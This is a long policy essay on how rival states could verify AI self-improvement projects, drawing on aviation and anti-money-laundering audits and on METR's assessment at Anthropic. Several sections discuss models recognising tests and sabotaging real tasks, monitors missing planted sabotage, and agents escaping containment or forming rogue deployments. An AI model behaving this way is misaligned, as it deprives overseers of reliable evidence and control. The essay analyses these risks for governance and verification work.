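A stricter version would make these trade limits a condition of certification. Normally, a government that punishes a rule-breaker bears the cost while others share the benefit, so each waits for someone else to act. If every member had already written the limits into its own law, they would apply automatically, and a government would have to change its law to avoid them. This version would be harder to launch, however, and if one very large market left, others might follow.

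Trager and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Steven Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties with a trade component are much more likely to work, but the study supports this only in part. Most of the treaties it covered failed to produce their intended effects, and the exceptions were treaties that were themselves about trade and finance. Hoffman and colleagues did find signs that enforcement provisions could help in other fields, including security, but that is weaker than evidence that trade limits would make an AI safety agreement work.

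### How ICAO audits aviation regulators

One model for the IAIO is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel. Under the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created ICAO, a country must accept another country's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates that meet ICAO's minimum standards. Governments therefore depend on foreign regulators whose work they rarely see. ICAO issues no licences, but since 1999 it has audited the regulators that do. By January 2025 it had done audit work in 187 countries, which handle 99% of international air traffic, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*.

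The auditors work through a standard list of questions. ICAO assigns each question to one of eight areas, such as pilot licensing or airworthiness, and to one of eight "critical elements" of supervision. Five elements are things a regulator needs before it can do its job: a basic aviation law, detailed regulations, an organisation, qualified staff and technical guidance. The other three are the main parts of that job, which are licensing people and companies, continuing to inspect them, and making them fix any faults.

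The glossary of the software company Aviatize gives the formula for the main score:

Effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A country that answers 450 of 500 applicable questions satisfactorily scores 90%. The 50 failures might be scattered across the whole system, or they might all concern the inspection of airlines that are already flying, which would be much more worrying. The overall score would be the same either way, though ICAO can also calculate separate scores for each area and element, which could reveal the difference. Experts who reviewed the programme found that some questions had nothing to do with safety oversight. ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA* concludes that such questions make a country's score partly a measure of something else.

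ICAO issues a separate warning for urgent cases, called a "significant safety concern", when a regulator lets someone keep using a licence or approval without meeting the minimum requirements, creating an immediate risk. ICAO's *Safety Audit Results* explains that the warning is about the regulator's supervision and does not necessarily mean that the country's airlines or aircraft are unsafe.

A country with poor audit results writes a plan to fix the problems, and ICAO later checks its progress. ICAO can do this from documents for some findings, mostly those about laws, staff and guidance, but it sends a team before lifting a significant safety concern. It chooses which countries to audit partly by risk and past results. Countries have some influence over the timing. For example, ICAO postponed an audit of the Philippines at the country's request.

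ICAO cannot ground an airline, so the penalty for a bad audit comes from other governments. The FAA makes its own assessment of whether a foreign regulator meets ICAO's standards. If the regulator doesn't, the FAA can stop that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

Thailand shows how auditing a regulator can work. ICAO audited the Thai regulator in January 2015 and found that it satisfied only 21 of 100 criteria, according to Payload Asia's *ICAO officially issues an SSC against Thailand*. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, ICAO declared a significant safety concern that June, and the FAA downgraded Thailand in December. The Thai government replaced its regulator with a new authority, which re-examined every airline that flew abroad. In September 2017, the new authority suspended the international flights of airlines that had not yet passed.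 ICAO lifted its concern the next month. The audit changed what the regulator did, but this took more than two years and pressure from several countries that Thai airlines needed to fly to.

### How the FATF lists countries

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its "mutual evaluations", officials from other countries read a country's laws, then spend about two weeks there interviewing regulators, police and banks. They write a report, and the FATF's members discuss it and agree on the country's grades.

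A country gets one set of grades for how well its laws match the FATF's 40 recommendations and another for how well its system achieves 11 "immediate outcomes", such as supervisors making banks control their risks. Trager and colleagues expect the IAIO to use a similar outcomes test, so that State A could not earn a certificate just by passing a good law.

The worst performers may end up on one of two public lists. In the round of evaluations that began in 2014, a country qualified for closer review if, for example, it got one of the two lowest effectiveness grades on at least nine of the 11 outcomes, including the lowest grade on at least two. It then usually had a year to improve. If it did not improve enough, it could be put on the "grey list", which meant agreeing to a plan with deadlines. For countries on the "black list", the FATF asks its members to apply extra checks or, in the most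 serious cases, countermeasures.

Grey-listing has no automatic penalty, but Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, economists at the International Monetary Fund, estimated in 2021 that it reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries made terrorist financing a crime faster than other countries did.

Such pressure seems less likely to work on a superpower. The FATF has grey-listed some of its own members, including Turkey and South Africa, but never the United States, even though it rated American rules on identifying company owners as non-compliant in 2016. The United States did well enough in other areas to avoid meeting the criteria for listing, so this does not prove favouritism. Still, it is much easier for a bank to be wary of customers from a small economy than to avoid the dollar. If State A produced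 many of the world's best models, other countries would hurt themselves badly by refusing every product that its AI had helped to make.

### Better grades and better supervision

Countries do improve their grades. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's ICAO audit score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% after a follow-up visit in April 2026. The follow-up team collected evidence of progress on the faults found in 2023, so Nigeria evidently corrected many of them. The increase is weaker evidence about parts of its supervision that the auditors had not criticised.

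Trager and colleagues also cite civil aviation's safety record. Accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew several thousandfold. ICAO's standards probably helped, but its audits began 55 years into that period, and aircraft, navigation and weather forecasting also improved enormously during it. The figures therefore don't show how much auditing regulators contributed.

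Their evidence on the FATF is that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they acknowledge that money laundering itself is hard to measure. An experiment by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, described in *Global Shell Games* (2014), gives some reason for doubt. Posing as customers who wanted an untraceable company, the researchers sent more than 7,000 emails to firms around the world that set up companies. Nearly half of the replies did not ask for proper proof of identity. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy international pressure, followed the rules better than firms in rich countries such as the United States. That suggests that pressure can work, but also that a country's reputation is a poor guide to whether its firms check customers' identities.

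The IAIO could test State A's regulator by sending it a fake application for a project with a serious hidden flaw. The regulator would fail if it approved the project. This test would be much more realistic than an interview, but a convincing fake would be hard to write for a country where only a few companies could carry out such a project, because the regulator would know them all.

In aviation, too, a regulator has received a passing grade despite bad supervision. In June 2020 Pakistan's aviation minister told parliament that 262 of the country's 860 active pilots had suspect licences, in some cases because someone else had sat their exams. Pakistan later cleared many of them but cancelled 50 licences. The FAA had rated Pakistan's regulator as meeting ICAO's standards, but withdrew that rating within weeks of the minister's statement. A Pakistani inquiry had discovered the problem, which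 the foreign assessors had missed.

When the United States certified the Boeing 737 MAX, it had long scored well above the world average in ICAO audits. Its regulator had the laws, staff and experience that these audits measure, but it still did not understand MCAS. The case is more a warning about AI than a criticism of ICAO, because a new AI project may depend on a detail that even a well-run regulator has not thought to ask about.

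### OpenAI's proposal for shared standards

Auditors need standards to audit against, and Trager and colleagues left most of the technical content of those standards open. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on 21 September 2026, mainly addresses that content. The company asked the United States to lead other countries in developing technical standards for the most advanced models, including standards on recursive self-improvement. The work would build on the existing AI safety institutes and run through the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

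Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants the US to lead global AI standards*, lists three subjects that the standards could cover:

- how to measure progress in self-improvement, including how much research inside a company is autonomous
- how people should oversee the work, including which automated research should trigger immediate human review
- how to classify, track and report incidents, with common levels of severity

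The incident rules would cover both tests before release and use in the real world, an OpenAI official told Axios.

If State A adopted such standards and applied them honestly, State B would understand State A's findings much better. Both regulators would measure AI's share of the work with the same task list and scale. State B would also know what State A meant by a serious incident and which of the agents' actions should have brought in a person.

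An international reviewer that audited only the regulator would not know whether the project was safe enough to go ahead. OpenAI wrote that the standards "would not be licenses, mandatory prerelease review, or approval requirements", and that each government would decide whether and how to put them into law. State A could adopt all of them without giving any regulator the power to stop a project. OpenAI made a similar proposal for the United States in June, when it said the American centre should evaluate the most capable models and recommend precautions but not approve or block their release.

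State B would also need a way to tell whether State A had applied the standards. OpenAI compares its plan to aviation, where countries share technical standards and keep their own authority, but in aviation ICAO also audits the countries. OpenAI has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will write specifications that third parties can use to check whether an AI system meets a standard. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says this should produce clearer and more reusable evidence. State B could use that evidence if it trusted the third party.

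A country may not accept standards developed under a rival's leadership. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards*, doubts that China would join a framework built around American rules, and notes that China has announced its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries. OpenAI also argued that leading the effort would help the United States compete over whose AI the world adopts, which may persuade Washington but gives Beijing a reason to refuse.

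### What a certificate would tell State B about one project

An audit gives State B useful information because a sound regulator is more likely to make a sound finding. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a sound regulator's approvals are wrong, compared with 20% of a weak one's, and that State B thinks State A's regulator is equally likely to be either. The chance that an approval is wrong is then 11%. Now suppose the IAIO's audit passes 90% of sound regulators and 30% of weak ones. If State A's regulator passes, the chance that it is sound rises from 50% to 75%, and the chance that its approval is wrong falls from 11% to 6.5%.

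That is a large improvement for an ordinary project. But suppose there is a 30% chance that State A's government would force through a bad approval for its most important project, whatever the regulator thought. The audit would then lower the overall chance of a wrong approval only from about 38% to 35%. The audit is just as accurate, but most of the risk comes from government interference, which it does not measure.

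Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, who compared the IAEA's inspections with those of a lift company. If a sign said that the owner of the house had inspected the lift, he said, "maybe there wouldn't be the same credibility". They use the remark to explain why small countries might want the IAIO to inspect their companies. Blix's point is also a good objection to relying on State A's regulator when State A's government badly wants the project to succeed.

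Secret projects are a separate problem because the IAIO would cover only civilian AI. That excludes anything built under the direct authority of the state for purposes such as defence or intelligence, so State A could keep its certificate while running a military project that IAIO auditors had no right to ask about. The auditors also could not rely on published law to learn how State A controlled such work. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left out defence and national security because governments often use unpublished rules there, and outsiders cannot tell whether an unpublished rule exists.

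Trager and colleagues propose, as a partial remedy, that the IAIO track who owns advanced chips and where they are. If many chips had no declared use, the auditors could ask State A to explain. Like direct technical checks by outsiders, these records would provide evidence about the projects themselves, and they would be more useful to State B than another interview with the regulator.

Audits of a regulator can also go out of date. The FATF now aims to evaluate each country about every six years, but AI research can change greatly within months, as it did at Anthropic. Auditors could find State A's inspectors well trained for one kind of research, and developers could have stopped doing it by the time State B read the report. More frequent audits would help, as would a rule suspending the certificate if the regulator lost key staff or access.

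### Cost, sovereignty and secrecy

Defenders of certification can reply that no international body could deliver what State B is asking for. One audit of a regulator covers every project it handles, so it costs much less than inspecting them all. Countries without the money or experts for their own regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies, while their governments remain responsible for penalties. This argument is strong for most of the world, where the usual problem is a lack of expertise, but State A has plenty of expertise and State B doubts its motives.

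Certification would also leave more power with governments. The IAIO would set minimum standards, but each country could choose how to meet them, and its own officials would deal with its companies. The most powerful countries might accept this more readily than inspections like the IAEA's, which the nuclear-weapon states never had to accept in full. A modest system would probably do more good than a strict one if State A would join only the modest one.

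The best argument made by defenders of certification is that it protects secrets. International inspectors who looked closely enough to judge a project's safety would probably learn secrets that could reach rivals. Under certification, State A's regulator would see the training methods, and the IAIO would see only how the regulator worked.

The firewall has a drawback, as Trager and colleagues recognise. Suppose a developer finds a way to train a model with a tenth of the computing power. The IAIO would need to lower its licensing threshold, but telling it why could reveal the discovery to competitors. State A could recommend a new threshold without giving the technical reason, much as governments give the IAEA intelligence without revealing their sources. But State B might well suspect that State A had chosen the threshold to suit its own developers.

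States with advanced AI industries could also audit each other's regulators directly, as the FAA audits foreign aviation regulators alongside ICAO. State B might ask to follow State A's regulator through one current case, as FDA staff watched European auditors at work. State B's auditors could then see whether the regulator asked difficult questions about an important project, but they would be working behind the firewall.

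## What a national regulator can establish about AI self-improvement

An auditor who follows State A's regulator through a case can see whether it asks hard questions, but the approval is only as good as the answers. For the hypothetical project, the approval rests on five claims:

- AI does a stated share of the research and speeds it up by a stated amount.
- The project uses no more than a stated amount of computing power.
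- The models have certain abilities and lack certain others.
- The responsible staff understand the work and can stop it.
- The monitoring catches forbidden actions, and the containment keeps the agents inside the developer's systems.

No regulator has yet had to establish all five. METR has attempted the first at Anthropic, with more access than most regulators have had anywhere.

### How much AI speeds up the research

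METR placed a small team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal figures on benchmark scores, training, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge but did not pay it. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

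The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. METR found that the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise it.

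METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, though it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. This attribution is much less certain than the benchmark trend. A regulator with the scores could recalculate the trend, but it could not observe how quickly Anthropic would have progressed on the same research without AI.

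Small differences in interpretation can decide whether a developer has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if the increase is plausibly attributable to AI. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from the same estimates that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. A regulator could defend either answer, depending on whether it requires AI to account for the whole factor of two or only most of it.

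Regulators could also give very different figures for the same project by measuring different things. Cotra estimates how much AI must be multiplying researchers' labour if overall progress has doubled. Suppose that, before the acceleration, extra training compute added c a year to progress and better methods added a, both on a logarithmic scale. If the total doubles while c stays the same, better methods must contribute 2a + c, or 2 + c/a times as much as before. That is 2.5 times if c is half of a, and 3 times if they are equal. Cotra widens the range to 2–3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

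Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast requires four to nine times the labour. Because each further discovery is also harder to make, Cotra estimates that about ten times the labour is needed. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

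The agreement between ten and twelve is weaker support than it appears. METR (2026) found that the staff survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Output figures also need interpretation. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) infers from this that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree. State A's regulator could honestly report a twofold or tenfold speed-up, and State B would need to know whether the number referred to the models' progress or the researchers' labour.

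### What the redactions mean for a foreign reader

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed key evidence, including intermediate measures, estimates of progress in training methods, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the current acceleration to AI are also missing. According to METR, Anthropic said it removed the confidential details because they could help its competitors move faster.

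Foreign readers can re-examine the published benchmark trend, but not much else. One outsider redrew the charts in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a set of short posts on the forum LessWrong. The new charts suggested that the scores also fitted a one-off jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the results from public models alone could be explained by one jump with no lasting acceleration, but that the unreleased models rule this out. State B could therefore test every model State A's developer had released and still misjudge how fast the developer was progressing.

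A published summary can also be defensible and still give the wrong impression. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. A reader in State B would probably have assumed a larger margin below two than Anthropic's numbers supported.

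Part of METR's arrangement with Anthropic is worth copying. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. If State A's regulator did the same, State B would at least know which findings it had to take on trust.

A rival government would have to trust the people who had seen the evidence. METR disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see the full report, which American legislators could try to obtain by subpoena. A rival government cannot do that, and Anthropic's reason for the redactions applies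 most strongly to a rival.

### Computing power

A regulator can establish total computing power more firmly than anything else on the list. Chips leave purchase records and draw electricity, and the software that assigns work to them keeps logs. The calculation is simple:

Computing used = number of chips × top speed × time × share of top speed achieved

Suppose the developer runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together they can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. If the run averaged between 30% and 50% of top speed, the actual total was between 0.8 × 10²⁵ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. The regulator can calculate the maximum from the number of chips and the dates, but it needs the logs to determine whether the run passed 10²⁵, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk.

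A regulator would find it harder to establish what the computing was used for, because the same chips can serve customers in the afternoon and run the agents' experiments at night. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives compute and training information as examples of what is too commercially sensitive to publish. A regulator with the legal power to demand the records would not have to accept commercial sensitivity as a reason to leave the question out.

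Even perfect computing records would not give a regulator the check that the IAEA gets from a plutonium balance, because nothing is conserved when a developer turns computing into a more capable model. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After one year, a run of 10²⁶ operations would produce a model that would previously have needed 3 × 10²⁶. If automated research fitted two years' improvement into that year, the same run would produce a model that would previously have needed 9 × 10²⁶. The regulator's accounts would show 10²⁶ in both cases, so a developer could conceal a much better method without leaving a gap in them.

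### What the models can do

If a model completes a task in a test, the regulator knows it can do that task. Failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because the testers may have given poor instructions or too little computing power, or the model may have held back. Approval depends mainly on what the model cannot do, so it relies mainly on this weaker evidence.

The tests are also getting worse at distinguishing between models' abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. Once models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the benchmark can no longer show how much better the next model is, and Bot Mutiny reports that this is increasingly true of the benchmarks Anthropic uses.

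A regulator would also have to test the model the developer is using internally, which may be months ahead of anything on sale. As a precedent, METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report, according to its *Progress Report* (2026).

Models may also recognise that they are being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1, compared with 0.92 for people. Models have improved a great deal since then. According to a summary by PulseAugur, METR's reviewers of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 were concerned that the model's awareness of being tested could weaken the assessment of whether it behaves as intended.

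Suppose State A's agents would sabotage 5% of tasks they took to be real, but behave perfectly whenever they recognised a test. If they never recognised one, 200 tests would almost certainly reveal the sabotage. If they recognised 90% of tests, they would sabotage only 0.5% of them, and the regulator would have about a 37% chance of seeing no sabotage in all 200. The regulator could make the tests harder to recognise by building them from real tasks and hiding them in the agents' ordinary work, but it could not easily prove that the agents had failed to notice them.

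### Whether people still understand the work

People supervise the 26% of Anthropic's research that Claude leads, but they do not have to understand it, as Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) observe in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. They quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects was rising while review comments per line were falling. They also cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well and, on average, worked little faster.

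The proposed "comprehension audit" resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. Independent auditors would spend months inside the company and examine selected contributions, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained. Even if hundreds of agents worked on a contribution, the people who directed it and accepted the results would have to answer questions about all of it.

The auditors study the work before notifying the staff who approved it, then call a meeting too soon for anyone to cram. For perhaps 90 minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. The auditors try to establish whether the staff understood the work when they approved it. At least one person has to be able to answer questions about each important aspect.

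The result is a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of any system that depends on the contribution, even for internal use, until the auditors confirm that it has fixed the problem. Repeated failures can cause a team to lose its authority to release anything. If the meeting does not take place in time, the same restrictions apply until it does, so a company gains nothing by avoiding the auditors.

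If a fraction f of contributions would fail an audit, and auditors check n contributions at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to calculate how many audits are needed.

| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance of finding one | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
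| 25% | 9 | 17 |

A regulator could manage 17 audits a quarter, enough to reveal whether understanding had broken down across the company. The audits would probably miss a single misunderstood change among thousands, which might be enough to spoil a model. Auditors can look for warning signs as well as choosing at random, and Bodkin and colleagues expect them to rely on warning signs when failures are rare.

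I don't think comprehension audits can prove that a model is safe, because staff only have to explain the causes of its behaviour as well as the rest of the field can.

Staff could pass without knowing what the model will do, because a pass only means that they know how they trained it. The auditors would also need to be about as expert as the staff they examine, and few governments employ many such people. A grade would appeal to State B because it reveals very little about the training method, so State A could share it more freely than the measurements Anthropic redacted. But State B would still have to rely on the judgement of examiners it had not chosen.

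### Whether people can stop and contain it

A regulator can run a drill to test whether a developer can shut down its AI agents. It orders a halt without warning, times how long the developer takes to shut down every agent, and checks whether any agent restarts or keeps a working password. The drill provides good evidence about the equipment and procedures, but weak evidence about whether the developer could stop an agent that tries to avoid being shut down. It also cannot show that the company's leaders would order a halt while they were ahead of their competitors.

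Bodkin and colleagues describe a way to test monitoring called "oversight red-teaming", in which a company directs an AI system to sabotage experiments and checks whether its normal monitoring detects the sabotage. The regulator's test with 200 planted actions, described earlier, was of this kind. The monitor missed four, or 2%, but with only 200 trials the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.5% to 5%. The figure also applies only to the kinds of sabotage the testers thought of. Bot Mutiny reports that outside testers have already found gaps in one developer's monitoring of its own agents, so a regulator should not accept a written description of monitoring in place of a test.

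A regulator can show that particular ways for AI agents to escape containment are closed, but it can't show that it has found them all. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says that AI agents have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. METR's Frontier Risk Report concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents runs on its own without people knowing.

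### How quickly findings expire

If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, it made as much progress in the eleven weeks METR spent there as it once made in about 22. Its public position also changed quickly. In August it said AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but by early November, according to Cotra, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

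Each finding goes out of date for a different reason. A count of chips is accurate until the developer installs more. A test of a model's abilities applies only to that version, with the tools and computing power it had at the time. A monitoring test loses much of its value when the developer gives the agents a more capable model, which may be better at evading the monitoring. A finding that staff understand a system no longer holds once the people who understand it leave. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues would give the remaining staff about two months to regain that understanding before they had to stop making changes.

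A single expiry date for the whole approval would therefore be crude. State A's regulator could instead record the model version, the number of agents and their permissions with each finding. State B could then treat a finding as out of date when any of these changed substantially.

### What regulators may demand

A regulator may know which evidence it needs but have no right to obtain it. In late 2026, regulators' powers differed considerably across the main jurisdictions, but most applied to products offered to the public.

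| Jurisdiction | Access before release | Internal use | Outside audits | Power to stop work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal government | By agreement with the developer | No general reporting duty | Voluntary pledge | No licensing system |
| US states | No general right to test models | California requires summaries of risk assessments | Illinois will require them from 2028 | Mainly fines |
| European Union | Early notice of the largest models | Legally uncertain | The Commission can appoint experts | Can restrict or withdraw a model from the market |
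| United Kingdom | By agreement with the developer | No specific controls | No legal requirement | No specific power |
| China | Assessment and filing before many public launches | Mostly outside the rules for public services | Official inspections of public services | Can suspend a public service |

In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models with the developers' consent. Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, and Anthropic has since given a METR team what it calls "employee-like access". Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. These commitments are not legally binding, and a company can narrow an audit it has invited, as Anthropic did with the check on its computing.

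Some US states have gone further. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, and to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of those risks. This is one of the few legal duties anywhere that applies to a project like State A's before release. But the developer makes the assessments, and the state receives only summaries. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Those audits do not begin until 2028, which is a very long time at the pace of change at Anthropic in 2026.

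The EU has the strongest written powers over general-purpose models. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the threshold of 10²⁵ operations of training compute, which may be before release. The Commission can demand documents and request access to source code, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

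It is much less clear whether the Commission could use these powers on a model that never leaves the company. The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market, but its preamble also says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations, so the developer and the Commission could each cite text in their favour. Article 14 requires that people overseeing high-risk AI systems can understand them, but it does not settle whether a company's researchers must understand their own agents' work.

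Britain has the opposite combination, with experienced testers and few powers. Its AI Security Institute had tested over 30 models by April 2026, according to a minister's written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). *Guardrails for growth* emphasises that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about safety. It identifies ten gaps, including a lack of powers to obtain models and halt their deployment, insufficient controls on internal use and containment, and no independent verification of safety claims. Most leading developers are also American or Chinese and therefore beyond Britain's legal reach.

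A foreign government also cannot always find out what the institute has examined. When asked in January which companies had given the institute early access, Narayan replied that the government does not give a running commentary on models being tested. The committee wants new laws, and the campaign group ControlAI has drafted one, the *UK ASI Security Bill*. The bill lists the kinds of automated research it covers, from choosing hypotheses and generating training data to changing an AI system's rewards and designing chips. Taken literally, the list describes much of what the leading companies already do, so a regulator using it would have a lot to inspect from the start.

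China's main rules, like Europe's, concentrate on what reaches the public. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require providers to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing before launching services that could influence public opinion. Officials can inspect a provider, ask about its training data and algorithms, and order it to suspend a service. But Article 2 exempts organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China.

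A second Chinese text, the *Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review (Trial)* (2023), does cover research. It requires institutions doing ethically sensitive AI research to have a review committee, and adds an outside expert review for certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems for settings that carry safety or health risks. Agents that train other models might or might not need this outside review. The first review takes place inside the developer's institution, so State B would learn little from it about the government's independence. In practice, Chinese officials could probably stop a company's project without any specific AI law, but that power would not help State B find out what they knew when they let a project continue.

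### What State A's regulator could support now

With full access to the developer, State A's regulator could support a few findings today. It could give an upper limit on the computing used at the sites it had inspected and calculate how fast benchmark scores were rising. It could also report which tests the models had passed, how many planted actions the monitor caught, and how long an emergency halt took. It could add comprehension audits within months if it could find the auditors.

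A national regulator would still have to take the developer's word that the logs are complete, that much of the computing was used for its stated purpose, and that there are no other models or projects. It could estimate how much of the acceleration was due to AI, but only as a judgement. Nobody can yet provide firm evidence that a very capable model lacks a dangerous ability, or that it would behave the same way with no sign that it was being tested.

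State A's regulator should present these two groups of findings differently. It could label each statement as measured, tested, inferred or reported by the developer. An approval that rested mostly on inferences and the developer's reports would then look much weaker, and State B would know much better what to check for itself.

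## The independent checks that outsiders could make

State B can gather some evidence of its own, so it does not have to simply believe or ignore State A's regulator. Researchers have proposed dozens of ways to gather such evidence. Rules in the United States, the European Union and China already call for developers to report on their own systems, but the United Nations' *verification of frontier ai* (2025), a brief from its scientific advisers, concludes that such reports do not replace outside checks.

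*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song et al., 2026) divides the methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The paper has American, Chinese and European authors, so people on both sides of the main rivalry in AI were at least willing to sign the same list.

Suppose State A declares that a training run used 10²⁵ operations. Oversight means that people visit the site, read logs and question engineers. Proof means that State A supplies something State B can check by calculation, such as pieces of the run to repeat. Infrastructure means that equipment in or around the data centre records what the chips are doing, for example by measuring their power use. Shih and colleagues call the three complementary. Repeating a calculation gives very good evidence about the work State A handed over, but only an inspector or a meter can show that State A handed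 over all of it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checks more finely, into six "layers". Three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The other three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, taps on the cables between chips, and sensors for things like power. Proof has no layer of its own, because the calculations use whatever data the equipment collects. Baker and colleagues think any one layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself, so anyone cheating would have to get past all six.

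That is only reassuring if the layers fail independently. If three independent layers each had an even chance of catching a violation, State A would escape all three one time in eight. But a small, loyal team with good security would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence at the same time, so the chance of escape could be much higher.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider three goals a state might have: finding the chips, ruling out a large training run on them, and confirming that a test of a model is genuine. They also point out that access can often replace missing technology, since a state without tamper-proof sensors can send more inspectors.

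Most of this work concerns large training runs, whereas State A's agents will spend much of their time on experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) is more relevant because it covers 28 ways to check limits on research, including research done by AI. But Scher is writing about a halt, during which progress itself would be a warning sign. State B wants to know whether an approved project, which is supposed to make progress, is still the one State A described.

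### The main checks

| Check | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it tests | Secrets it exposes | Does it work today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre inspection | Inspectors, site plans, access to the buildings | A count of the equipment, and camera footage | The site is as State A declared it | Hardware, layout, security arrangements | Yes, if State A opens the doors |
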